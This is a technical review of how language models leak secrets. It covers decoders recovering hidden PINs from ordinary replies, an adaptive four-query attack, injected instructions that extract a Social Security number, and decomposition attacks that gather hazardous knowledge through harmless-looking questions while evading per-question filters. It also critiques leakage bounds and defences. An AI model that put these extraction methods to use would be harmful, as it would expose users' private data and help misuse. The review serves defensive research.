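Fairoze and colleagues gave secret numbers to eight commercial models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model's instructions contained a random number of one, two, four or eight digits and an order never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. The models did not reveal the number in response to any of 160 direct requests.

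They then made 18 kinds of ordinary requests unrelated to the secret, including requests for lists of random numbers, recipes, trivia quizzes and short stories. For each model and length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies to each kind of request. They trained separate decoders for each model, most based on a small open language model, and tested them on a tenth of the secrets.

For one-digit secrets, the best decoders were right every time on six of the eight models. These were the highest rates of exact recovery for longer numbers:

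| Model | Digits | Exact recovery | Blind guess | Min-entropy leakage, at least | Size of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 100% | 1% | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 100% | 1% | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 82% | 0.01% | 13.0 bits | 13.3 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 44% | 0.01% | 12.1 bits | 13.3 bits |

The conversion for the third row is log₂(0.82/0.0001) = 13.0. For eight-digit numbers, the best result was 41% of individual digits correct, on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% by chance.

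The 82% came from an adaptive attack that sent only four requests to the model holding the secret. Each request asked for a list of random numbers, and each one after the first depended on the digits the decoder had already guessed. Fairoze and colleagues first had to query the public model 200,000 times with secrets of their own, which cost about $5,000 for Opus. An attacker would pay this once and could then use the decoder against anyone whose assistant runs on the same model.

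Without adaptation, exact recovery on Opus was 44%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, adaptation lowered recovery from 44% to 23%. The option to adapt never hurts an ideal attacker, who can always ignore earlier answers, so the drop reflects a weakness of this attack. It settles on each digit before moving to the next, so one early mistake spoils the rest.

Fairoze and colleagues report the best result across the different requests, decoders and numbers of replies. This is reasonable for a determined attacker, who would make the same choice, but it overstates what a typical reply reveals. Lists of numbers of the right length leaked most, while stories and conversations leaked almost nothing about a two-digit secret. The best of many scores is also likely to be partly luck. With about 100 test secrets, a score of 44% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is too small for luck to explain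 a result 4,400 times better than chance.

The attacker also needs to know the length of the secret, and the model's instructions must identify the value to protect. The attacker should know which model is under attack, although a decoder trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked to some extent on Claude Opus 4.6. Fairoze and colleagues also found that an attacker who plants instructions in a message can make an AI assistant disclose a Social Security number in disguised form.

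Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, were much more resistant. Fairoze and colleagues report that neither leaked more than chance at four digits or above. Their first-digit results are less clear, because at eight digits the decoder still got the first digit right more than 30% of the time for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Both models did leak shorter secrets. The best decoders recovered a one-digit secret 37% of the time from GPT-5.4 nano and 99% of the time from Grok 4.1 Fast. A secret can leak even through replies that contain no digits. Fairoze and colleagues took 178 requests that real users had sent to chatbots, gave the models a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the replies. Decoders using features such as reply length recovered the secret 26% of the time for GPT-5.4 nano, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 61% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 10% by chance. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets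 did no better than chance, which shows that the replies carried information about the secret.

### How avoiding a number reveals it

Fairoze and colleagues attribute much of the leakage to what they call suppression. A model told to protect the number 73 avoids writing 73 even where it should appear by chance. If a model lists random two-digit numbers, never writes 73, and picks evenly among the other 99 values, about 36 of those values will also be missing after 100 numbers. After 1,000 numbers, there is a 99.6% chance that 73 is the only value missing.

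None of these lists contains the secret, so a filter that searches for it would pass them all. A filter that removed 73 from the lists would create the same leak in a model that didn't already have it. Noninterference requires the model to write 73 exactly as often as it would if the secret were some other number.

With longer secrets, the models must have avoided similar numbers as well as the secret itself, or the secret must have influenced their choices in some other way. If a model avoided only 7305, the share of four-digit numbers starting with 7 would fall from 10% to 9.99%, far too little to detect in a list of 100. Yet first digits were the easiest to recover. With eight-digit secrets, the best decoder got Gemini 3.1 Pro's first digit right every time.

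The best evidence for suppression comes from contexts that contained several numbers of the same length, only one of which the model had to protect. With two-digit numbers, a decoder recovered the protected one from Gemini 3.1 Pro 54% to 62% of the time and did no better than chance on the other numbers. With four-digit numbers, it recovered the protected one from Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 0.3% and 2.3% of the time. These rates are 30 to 230 times better than chance, but far below the 82% that the best attack achieved on a nearly empty context. A real assistant's context contains many appointments and old messages, so it may leak much less than a nearly empty one.

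In tests by Fairoze and colleagues, stronger instructions to keep a secret often made it easier to recover. With two-digit secrets, a decoder got 64% of digits right when Opus had a long formal confidentiality policy, 43% under the standard instruction and 5% under a short, casual instruction to keep the number private. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about 70% under every wording. However, the decoder was trained only on replies given under the standard instruction. One trained on replies given under the casual instruction might recover more, so the 5% result does not show that the casual instruction is safe.

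Across the eight models, suppression and leakage have a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between leaky and resistant models. Opus suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did and leaked more.

Training may also affect how much a model leaks. OLMo-3-32B-Think is an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages. Decoders extracted at least 3.7 bits of a two-digit secret from the version before instruction training and at least 5.3 bits from the final version. The early version already leaked more than half the secret, so instruction training cannot be the only cause of the leak.

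If a secret has few possible values, developers could train a model to write each value equally often. Fairoze and colleagues see no clear way to extend this to secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list every phrase that a diagnosis or a family dispute might affect.

### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, studied leaks of this kind in prose, without training a decoder. They gave a model a secret word such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. The word itself never appeared. A second copy of the model then read two stories and picked the one written with a given secret word, which it would get right half the time by guessing. Each model made about 400 such choices. Holtzman and West repeated the test with a stronger instruction to avoid every theme, image or word associated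 with the secret:

| Model | Correct when told not to reveal the word | Correct when told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

A score well below 50% also reveals information. Under the stronger instruction, the reader of GPT-5.4's stories was wrong 91% of the time, so an attacker who reversed its choices would be right 91% of the time, a min-entropy leakage of 0.87 bits. Under the milder instruction, the same attacker would be right 58% of the time, a leakage of 0.22 bits, so telling GPT-5.4 to try harder roughly quadrupled the leak.

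The result was the opposite for an attacker who wanted to name the exact word. With up to 20 guesses per story, the reader found it in 45 of 210 stories under the milder instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. Whether the stronger instruction helps therefore depends on what the attacker wants, which is the reason for using gain functions.

The choice of reader affects these numbers too. Opus identified the right DeepSeek story 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself. DeepSeek's score of 48% under the stronger instruction could mean that its stories did not reveal the word, or that it was a poor reader.

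Short jokes revealed little about the secret word. Readers scored between 46% and 55%, near chance, because the models often told the same joke whatever the word was. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Scores were also near chance for most models' five-paragraph essays. Small models leaked little or nothing in stories, but readers scored about 84% on stories from larger models in the same two families.

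Comparing several stories could reveal more than reading one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to avoid all associations with its secret word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse. The story whose secret word was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. Nothing in that story points to a lighthouse, but a reader who had all 15 and was looking for the one that hid "lighthouse" could narrow it down to the four or five set elsewhere.

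Holtzman and West also found that when four models were not told to keep a word secret, readers of their stories were right about the word at least 97% of the time. A mild instruction therefore helped these models hide the word, whereas in the number experiments a casual instruction seemed to leak least. This makes sense because a model can write a story about a word in its prompt, but a PIN gives it no reason to change a list of random numbers. Wording that protects one kind of secret may therefore not protect another.

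Personal memories lie between these two cases. CIMemories, a benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, tests whether an assistant keeps irrelevant facts about its user out of its writing. Fairoze and colleagues used it to test whether a trained decoder could tell which of 15 memories Claude Opus 4.6 had in its context when it wrote a routine message. The decoder flagged 64% of the memories that were present and 32% of those that were absent. A judge that looked only for explicit mentions flagged 8% and 2.4%, respectively. At the judge's false alarm rate of 2.4%, the decoder found 14% of the memories that were present.

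In one example, Opus wrote an email explaining a change in someone's productivity at work. The decoder correctly inferred that Opus's context included a note about reading two books on adoption, although the email never mentioned the books. The average advantage was much smaller than for numbers, and all 15 memories came from a single user's profile, so this is early evidence.

### Sampling memorised text again and again

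A model can also reveal private data from its training. *Fragments to Facts* considers a model fine-tuned on patient records and an attacker who knows only that a patient has hypertension. It finds that fine-tuned models are susceptible to attacks that use one such fact to infer another, for example that the patient also has osteoarthritis.

Because a model's answers vary, a single one can greatly understate the risk. Suppose a certain prompt makes a model print a woman's phone number in 0.1% of its answers. If the answers are independent, the chance that her number appears at least once in $n$ answers is

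$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

This risk is 9.5% for 100 answers, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000. Private training can limit it in advance because its guarantee covers any number of answers.

A developer who sampled 100 answers would miss this leak nine times out of ten. After about 3,000 answers without the number, she could be 95% confident that the leak's rate was below 0.1%. Unlike a decoder's failure, this result sets an upper limit. The limit covers only answers that print the number in full, and it applies to only one prompt, so another prompt might still produce the number every time.

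Once the number has appeared, the attacker still has to recognise it. If he can test each candidate, for instance by calling it, one appearance is enough. Otherwise he has to look for a number that repeats. Suppose the other 99.9% of answers each contain a wrong number, spread evenly over about a million possibilities. In 1,000 answers the right number will probably appear only once or twice, so it may not stand out. In 5,000 answers it has an 88% chance of appearing at least three times, while the chance that at least one wrong number does so is about 2%. But if the model gives one wrong number especially often, the attacker will pick that one instead.

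### The minimum number of queries

A developer might hope to turn a measured rate of leakage into a safe number of queries. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula for this. Let $I$ be the largest mutual information between a single reply and the attacker's target, and let ε be the chance of error he will accept. They claim that every attacker, including one who adapts, needs at least

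$$N \ge \frac{\log_2 (1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries. If each reply leaks 0.1 bits, an attacker who wants to be 99% sure would need at least 67.

The claim is false. Suppose the target is a fair coin toss and the system reports it truthfully. Then $I$ is 1 bit, and the attacker knows the result after one query. The formula requires seven queries for an error rate of 1% and infinitely many for an error rate of zero.

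The formula can also fail when each query leaks little. Suppose the system reports the result of the coin toss in a random 10% of its replies and otherwise answers "don't know", so that each reply leaks 0.1 bits. After 38 queries, the attacker has a 1.8% chance of still not having seen the result. In that case he guesses and is right half the time, so his overall error rate is 0.9%. The formula would require 67 queries even for a 1% error rate.

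The proof starts correctly, with Fano's inequality. For a target $T$ with $K$ equally likely values, an attacker whose error rate after seeing the replies $Z$ is at most ε can have only limited uncertainty left:

$$H(T \mid Z) \le h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \log_2 (K-1)$$

This holds if ε is no higher than the error rate of a blind guess. Here $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. The replies must have supplied the rest of the original log₂ $K$ bits, so

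$$N I \ge \log_2 K - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2 (K-1)$$

provided each reply supplies at most $I$ bits. Kaneko and Baldwin instead argue that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂ (1/ε), and conclude that $NI$ must be at least log₂ (1/ε). But an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains is not a lower limit on the information received. As ε approaches zero, the remaining uncertainty disappears, while log₂ (1/ε) grows without limit.

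For a fair coin toss and replies that leak at most 0.1 bits each, the two formulas give these minimums:

| Acceptable error | Minimum queries, as claimed | Minimum queries, from Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 | 6 |
| 1% | 67 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 |

The claimed minimum can be true for a target with very many possible values, such as a long hidden prompt, but it is then too low to be useful. If the prompt holds 1,000 bits and the attacker accepts a 1% error rate, Fano's inequality gives a minimum leakage of 989 bits, whereas the claimed formula gives 6.6 bits.

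Fano's inequality also gives the minimum information an attack must have received to reach a given success rate. The best attack on Opus guessed a four-digit PIN with an error rate of 18%, which requires at least 10.2 bits. Its four replies therefore carried an average of at least 2.5 bits each.

Adaptive attackers require another correction, because Kaneko and Baldwin define $I$ using the attacker's beliefs before the first query, and a query can reveal more after he has learned something else. Suppose a secret bit is in one of two drawers, each equally likely, and opening the wrong drawer shows a random bit. An attacker who starts by opening either drawer gains 0.5 bits of information about the secret and its location. If he starts by asking for a hint about which drawer is right, and 11% of hints are wrong, he also gains 0.5 bits. But if he then opens the drawer the hint names, he gains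 another 0.89 bits. The two queries together leak 1.39 bits, although each leaks only 0.5 when made first.

To cover such attackers, $I$ must be the largest mutual information that any query could leak under any prior, which is the Shannon capacity of the most revealing query. In the drawer example, this capacity is 1 bit, so two queries can leak at most 2 bits.

Kaneko and Baldwin published the same theorem and proof at NeurIPS 2025. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from their university, MBZUAI, repeats the formula and suggests using it to set query limits. A developer who set limits this way could allow an attacker enough queries to succeed.

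### What the attack experiments support

Kaneko and Baldwin also measured attacks on seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. The attackers tried to extract hidden instructions, get past safety training or recover text that developers had tried to make a model forget. Some attackers could see only the model's answers, while others could also see its written reasoning, the probabilities it assigned to its words, or both.

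When attackers adapted their queries, the number they needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the average slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03. For attackers who did not adapt, the slopes were between −0.32 and 0.26. Attacks typically took about 1,000 queries when attackers saw only the answers, about 100 when they also saw word probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the full reasoning. Making the models' replies less varied lowered the estimated leakage and increased the number of queries needed.

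These results are good evidence that showing users a model's reasoning or word probabilities makes such attacks easier. They do not support the claimed minimum, because the error in that formula is in the numerator, and the correct formula also divides by $I$ and so predicts the same slope.

Kaneko and Baldwin report that no adaptive attack used fewer queries than the minimum given by their formula. But their estimates of $I$ are lower bounds, and underestimating $I$ makes the calculated minimum too high, so a better attack could need fewer queries than that.

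They also measured how much a reply revealed about whether the attack had succeeded, rather than about the hidden text. Success is a yes-or-no label, so it holds at most 1 bit, while a hidden prompt may hold thousands. An estimate of 0.1 bits per reply about success therefore does not limit how much of the prompt a reply can disclose.

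## Hazardous knowledge treated as a secret

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers protect hazardous knowledge in a similar way to a PIN, by limiting what an attacker can infer from all of a model's answers together. The secret is the right answer to a dangerous question, such as how to make a toxin. Unlike a PIN, which protects one person's account, this answer is the same whoever asks.

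Most safety tests check only whether a model produces a forbidden output. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, succeeds if it produces one. Glukhov and colleagues call someone who tries to force such an output a security adversary. They contrast this with an inferential adversary, who wants to know something and succeeds to the extent that his beliefs about it improve. In their example, someone who wants to cheat elderly people asks how to express empathy and how to gain a person's trust. Carers ask the same questions, and neither answer alone is a guide to fraud.

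### Scoring a change in belief

Impermissible information leakage measures the attacker's gain in belief in a forbidden answer. If he gives the right answer a probability of $p$ before the attack and $p'$ afterwards, the leakage is

$$p' \log_2 \frac{p'}{p}$$

An attacker whose belief rises from 0.25 to 0.9 gains 0.9 × log₂ 3.6, or about 1.66 bits.

The logarithm alone would give the same score, 3.17 bits, to a rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, even though in the second case the attacker still thinks the right answer is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying by the final belief changes the scores to 2.85 and 0.03 bits.

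For a single reply, mutual information corresponds to the fall in entropy, and min-entropy leakage to the rise in the probability of the attacker's best guess. The three measures can differ greatly for an attacker who starts with four equally likely options:

| Attacker's beliefs afterwards | Impermissible leakage | Fall in entropy | Rise in best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for the right answer, the rest shared equally | 1.66 bits | 1.37 bits | 1.85 bits |
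| 50% for the right answer, 50% for one wrong answer | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 100% for a wrong answer | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The last row is the main reason for the new measure. Mutual information adds up $p' \log_2 (p'/p)$ over every possible answer, so an attacker who becomes certain of a wrong answer counts as a failure of the defence. A developer has no reason to prevent that, so Glukhov and colleagues count only the forbidden answers.

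The new measure can also detect leaks that min-entropy leakage misses. The assistant with patient records had a min-entropy leakage of zero, although one of its replies raised the probability of illness from 10% to 40%. If "ill" is the forbidden conclusion, that reply scores 0.8 bits. It appears a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.2 bits.

### The 2024 experiment

Glukhov and colleagues tested their proposal on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They kept the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. Two much smaller models attacked Llama 3.1 70B, which had filters on both its inputs and its outputs. The small models asked it related harmless questions, and the researchers compared the small models' confidence in the correct option before and after. As a baseline, the same small models tried a jailbreak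 called PAIR.

This table gives the mean leakage with its standard error:

| Attacking model | Subject | Harmless questions | Jailbreak | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.0004 |

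Harmless questions did better than the jailbreak in all four comparisons, although chance could easily explain the difference for Mistral in chemistry. They also triggered fewer filter flags, averaging 0.34 per attack when Mistral attacked the biology questions, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak's aims conflict because its prompt must both get past the filter and obtain a clear answer to a question the filter forbids. Harmless questions avoid this conflict, and every reply can add information.

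The size of these scores is harder to interpret. The preprint does not give the base of its logarithms, so 0.95 could mean 0.95 bits or 1.37 bits. Overconfidence also raises the score. An attacker who starts at 25% for each option, reads nothing useful and becomes certain of a random option would score 2 bits a quarter of the time and zero otherwise, an average of 0.5 bits. The table has no control in which the attacker reads irrelevant answers, so it supports a comparison of the two attacks better than an estimate of how much either attacker learned.

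Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment for the conference version of *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, with 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions. They also counted how often an attacker who was wrong at first switched to the right answer. Harmless questions again worked better than the jailbreak, and they worked about as well on a version of Llama that had undergone unlearning, a type of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge.

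### Newer models and defences

WMDP was too easy for later tests, because attackers could answer many of its questions without help, and well-guarded models did not refuse them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore wrote harder biology questions. They kept 50 that models with strong safety training refused and weak models usually got wrong. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the seven models they tested:

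| Model under attack | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Harmless questions had their largest advantage over the jailbreak on GPT-5, the model that refused most consistently. Part of that advantage comes from counting refusals as wrong answers. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so an attacker who guessed whenever the jailbreak failed to get an answer could have scored up to about 39% on GPT-5, much closer to the 50.6% reached with harmless questions. Compared with guessing, 50.6% is a min-entropy leakage of about 1 bit out of a possible 2.

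Filters that checked one question at a time had difficulty recognising the attack. Brown and colleagues tested how well a filter could tell apart questions derived from refused tasks and similar questions derived from tasks that models answer. They measured this by AUC, the chance that the filter rates a random harmful question as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard filter scored 0.60, and training it on examples of the attack raised its score to 0.76. A larger model that reviewed the most suspicious questions in a user's history scored 0.86, although attackers who expected such a monitor could still make it much less precise.

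In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 600 harmful goals and eight models. They asked each model the same harmless questions, and a panel of four language models judged which model's combined answers would help more with the goal. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to give more help. DeepSeek's model gave comparatively little, probably because it refused 11% of the questions outright. GPT-5.2 refused only 2% outright and partly refused another 19%, but its partial refusals still contained useful fragments. The panel judged only which answers looked more useful, and nobody checked whether they would work in practice.

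Liao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why better models might be riskier. Let $R$ be the chance that someone can combine $k$ of a model's answers into a forbidden result, and let $R^*$ be the same chance for an ideal model that perfectly reproduces the patterns in its training data. They prove that

$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{k\Delta/2}$$

where Δ is the average amount by which the real model's prediction error exceeds the ideal model's, per answer. With five answers and Δ = 0.01, the two risks differ by at most 16 percentage points. But Δ covers a whole answer. A model with an excess error of 0.01 per token would have Δ = 1 for a 100-token answer, and the limit would be 158 percentage points, which rules out nothing. The theorem therefore does little to explain the experimental results for long answers.

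### A limit on what k answers reveal

Glukhov and colleagues define safety against inferential attackers as a limit on average leakage, which they call information censorship. Let $h$ be a record of $k$ questions and the model's answers, $A$ the set of forbidden answers, and Φ a set of priors that attackers might hold. A defence satisfies (k, ε)-information censorship if

$$\max_{p \in \Phi,\; q_1,\dots,q_k}\; \sum_h P(h) \sum_{a \in A} p(a \mid h) \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid h)}{p(a)} \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

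The maximum covers every prior in Φ and every choice of $k$ questions. Here ε is an amount of leakage, not the ε of differential privacy.

The proofs weight each record $h$ by the probability $P(h)$ that the attacker would assign to it beforehand, and this makes a large difference. Suppose he considers four options equally likely, B is the right and forbidden answer, and the model names the right option. His belief in B rises from 25% to 100%, a gain of 2 bits. But he expected the model to name B only a quarter of the time, so the average in the formula is 0.5 bits. For a single forbidden answer with a prior probability of $p$, the average cannot exceed $p \log_2 (1/p)$, which is at most 0.53 bits. Any ε above 0.53 bits would therefore permit complete disclosure of that answer.

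The gain measured in the experiments can also grow faster than the number of replies. If the first reply rules out options A and C and the second rules out C and D, either one alone raises the belief in B to 50% and scores 0.5 bits. Together they raise it to 100% and score 2 bits. Only the averages in the formula add up, with 0.25 bits for each reply and 0.5 bits for the pair.

Searching every combination of $k$ questions is impractical, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, so they try to derive a limit for $k$ answers from the limit for one. If no single answer leaks more than ε, their composition theorem gives

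$$\text{leakage from } k \text{ answers} \;\le\; k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j$$

The dependence term $D_j$ measures how much the $j$th answer depends on the earlier ones for someone who already knows the truth. Like the leakage, it counts only forbidden answers.

This theorem is false as printed, as the exclusive-or example shows. In that example, two outputs share a hidden coin and reveal the secret bit only as a pair. Suppose the forbidden conclusion is that the bit is 1, and the attacker gives it a probability of 25%. Neither output leaks anything alone, so ε is zero. Once we know the bit, one output determines the other, which is 1 bit of dependence. The theorem counts this dependence only when the bit is 1, so $D_2$ is 0.25 bits. Since ε is zero, the limit on average leakage is also 0.25 bits. But the pair reveals the bit, so the average leakage is 0.25 × log₂ 4 = 0.5 bits, which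 exceeds the limit.

The last step of the proof in the 2024 preprint is wrong because it adds up terms for all answers instead of only the forbidden ones. The inequality does hold for mutual information, which includes the terms for all answers. In the example, the mutual information is 0.81 bits and the full dependence term is 1 bit. Impermissible leakage is never larger than mutual information on average, so a designer can get a valid limit by using mutual information for every term on the right-hand side.

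When the answers are independent given the truth, the designer can also repair the theorem by including in Φ every belief that an attacker might reach during the attack. Each answer then leaks at most ε on average, whatever came before it, so $k$ answers leak at most $k\varepsilon$. The original theorem assumes a fixed list of questions, but this version also covers attackers who choose each question after reading the earlier answers.

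### Withholding answers at random

The 2024 preprint includes a simple defence that would satisfy such a limit. The system releases each answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns a blank. Chance alone decides, so a blank reveals nothing, unlike a refusal that depends on the secret. Average leakage falls in proportion to $t$, and the system can therefore keep it below ε per answer by setting

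$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{leakage of the most revealing answer}},\; 1\right)$$

Suppose the budget is 1 bit over 100 questions and the most revealing answer would leak 0.5 bits. Even if the dependence term is zero, each answer may leak only 0.01 bits, so $t$ is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and the system has to withhold 98% of its answers. If blanks are worthless to honest users, the model keeps only 2% of its usefulness, as Glukhov and colleagues prove for any question to which the mechanism applies. This would include harmless requests, such as those for soup recipes, because the formula uses the most revealing answer to any question.

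The protection is also weaker than it appears. An answer that names the right one of four equally likely options leaks 0.5 bits in this average. If each request has a 2% chance of getting that answer, an attacker who asks 100 times has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of receiving it at least once. This stays within the 1-bit budget because even full disclosure would use only 0.5 bits. To keep the chance of disclosure to 1% over 100 attempts, the system would have to release only about one answer in 10,000.

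A designer could have the system withhold answers less often for questions whose answers leak less. The system would then not withhold soup recipes, but only if it could correctly calculate how much each answer leaks.

### The cost to honest users

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on usefulness that applies to every defence of this kind. They measure usefulness as the mutual information between the model's reply and the answer an honest user wants. In words, the theorem is

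$$\text{honest user's gain} \;\le\; \varepsilon + H(\text{honest answer} \mid \text{attacker's answer}) + \text{permitted gain}$$

The middle term is the uncertainty about the honest user's question that would remain if she knew the answer to the attacker's question. The last term is what the reply reveals about permitted answers to the attacker's question. The limit must hold for every forbidden question and every prior in Φ, so the lowest value of the right-hand side applies.

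Suppose the answer to a pharmacist's question contains 10 bits of information, and the answer to a forbidden question would reveal 8 of them. If every possible answer to the forbidden question is forbidden, the last term is zero. With ε = 0.01, the pharmacist can then learn at most 2.01 bits. If she and the attacker want exactly the same fact, she can learn at most 0.01 bits. If the questions are unrelated, the limit is 10.01 bits, which doesn't restrict her because the full answer contains only 10.

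Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences will inevitably reduce usefulness to honest users. Their theorem supports this for questions whose answers overlap with forbidden knowledge, but it doesn't show that a model must become worse at unrelated tasks. The loss of the soup recipes comes from withholding every answer at the same rate, not from the general theorem.

### What a provider would have to know

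The guarantee covers only attackers whose priors are in Φ. A novice might give the right answer a probability of 1% and a chemist 60%, and the same reply can help them by very different amounts. A provider could include every possible prior over the answers, but the set would still omit knowledge that helps an attacker interpret a reply. Someone who already has the first output of the exclusive-or pair may still consider 0 and 1 equally likely, but the second output would reveal the secret to him.

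The provider also needs a list of forbidden questions and, for each one, the set of forbidden answers. This is easy for a multiple-choice test, but a request for malware has an enormous number of correct answers, and nobody can list questions about undiscovered dangers. Even for a small biology test set, Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions to get 50 usable ones. They treated an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it.

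Random withholding requires knowing an upper limit on how much the most revealing answer can leak. There are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts, so no provider can find that answer by trying them all. Tests with known attacks give only a lower limit, such as 0.5 bits. If a provider relies on that figure to release 2% of its answers, and the true maximum is 1 bit, the system may leak twice its budget.

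The proofs also assume that the attacker updates his beliefs correctly, which requires him to know how reliable the model is. In response to concerns about dependence between outputs, Glukhov and colleagues argue that leakage is additive if there is one true answer, the model has learned it, and it determines every output. These conditions describe a model that is accurate about settled facts, but a real model may have learned something false about a chemical and repeat it in several answers. Someone who knew the truth could then use one answer to predict the mistake in the next, so the dependence term would not be zero. An attacker who treated these answers as independent confirmation could become confident in the wrong procedure, which would count as no leakage.

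### Unlearning and imperfect filters

Glukhov and colleagues suggest that unlearning may be a promising way to build defences with guarantees, since a model cannot reveal knowledge it doesn't contain. They add that researchers would need to develop unlearning methods with such guarantees. These are needed because, in their own results, harmless questions still worked on an unlearned model.

A model may also be able to reconstruct a missing answer from the facts that remain. Liao and colleagues took 100 ordinary how-to instructions and put supporting facts for each one into a training collection, but left out the instructions. Larger models gave the missing instructions higher probabilities. This is only weak evidence of reconstruction, because larger models predict text better in general. The training data also included the supporting facts for the comparison instructions, so the comparison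 could not separate reconstruction from better general prediction.

Glukhov and colleagues compare AI safety today with the early days of data privacy, when organisations removed names from databases and attackers identified people by combining the remaining details. Differential privacy replaced that approach with a measurable limit on each person's added risk. The comparison is a good argument for measuring what several answers reveal together. But a database owner knows which records to protect and can calculate how much one record changes a count, while a chatbot provider has no complete list of dangerous facts and can't calculate how much each answer reveals about them.

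Filters that offer no such guarantee can still force attackers to send more queries. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, halving the leakage per reply roughly doubled the number of queries an adaptive attacker needed. More queries also give a monitor more chances to notice the attack. Suppose each query carries an independent 1% risk that the provider detects and permanently blocks the attacker. An attack of 10 queries would escape detection 90% of the time, one of 100 queries 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 queries about once in 23,000 attempts.

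The experiments on newer models give this approach some support. Outright refusals left less for an attacker to combine, and monitoring a user's history worked better than checking each question separately. But GPT-5 answered only 48% of the harmless-looking questions that Brown and colleagues used in their attack, so it may often refuse honest users with similar questions. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a provider who cannot tell which requests belong together faces a trade-off between stopping attacks and serving honest users. All ten policies they tested either failed to stop attacks or blocked too many honest requests. One possible remedy they suggest is making new identities costly.

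## Knowledge that could be worked out without the model

Vulnerability, mutual information and impermissible information leakage all assume an attacker with unlimited computing power, who knows everything that follows from the facts he has. This assumption is cautious for a random PIN, which no amount of computing can reveal without an output that depends on it, but not for hazardous knowledge. If the answer to a dangerous question follows from published facts, this attacker gives it a probability of 1 before he asks a model anything. No reply can raise that probability, so by these measures the model leaks zero bits, however much it helps a real attacker.

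Factoring shows how large the error can be. Anyone can factor 8,051 into two primes by trying 2, 3, 5 and so on until they find that it equals 83 × 97, so a chatbot that prints these factors saves a few minutes' work. The same method would work in principle for a 617-digit product of two primes with about 309 digits each, but no publicly known method can factor such a number in a practical amount of time on existing computers. A chatbot that printed those factors would give the user a result they could not feasibly compute. Min-entropy leakage is log₂ (1/1) = 0 in both cases, because an ideal attacker who knows the product also knows the factors.

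RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A website's owner picks two large primes at random, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Publishing the product is harmless in practice, but by the standard measures it leaks the entire secret, and a later leak of the primes themselves reveals nothing new. A leakage budget based on these measures would therefore count the whole leak against the product and none of it against the primes.

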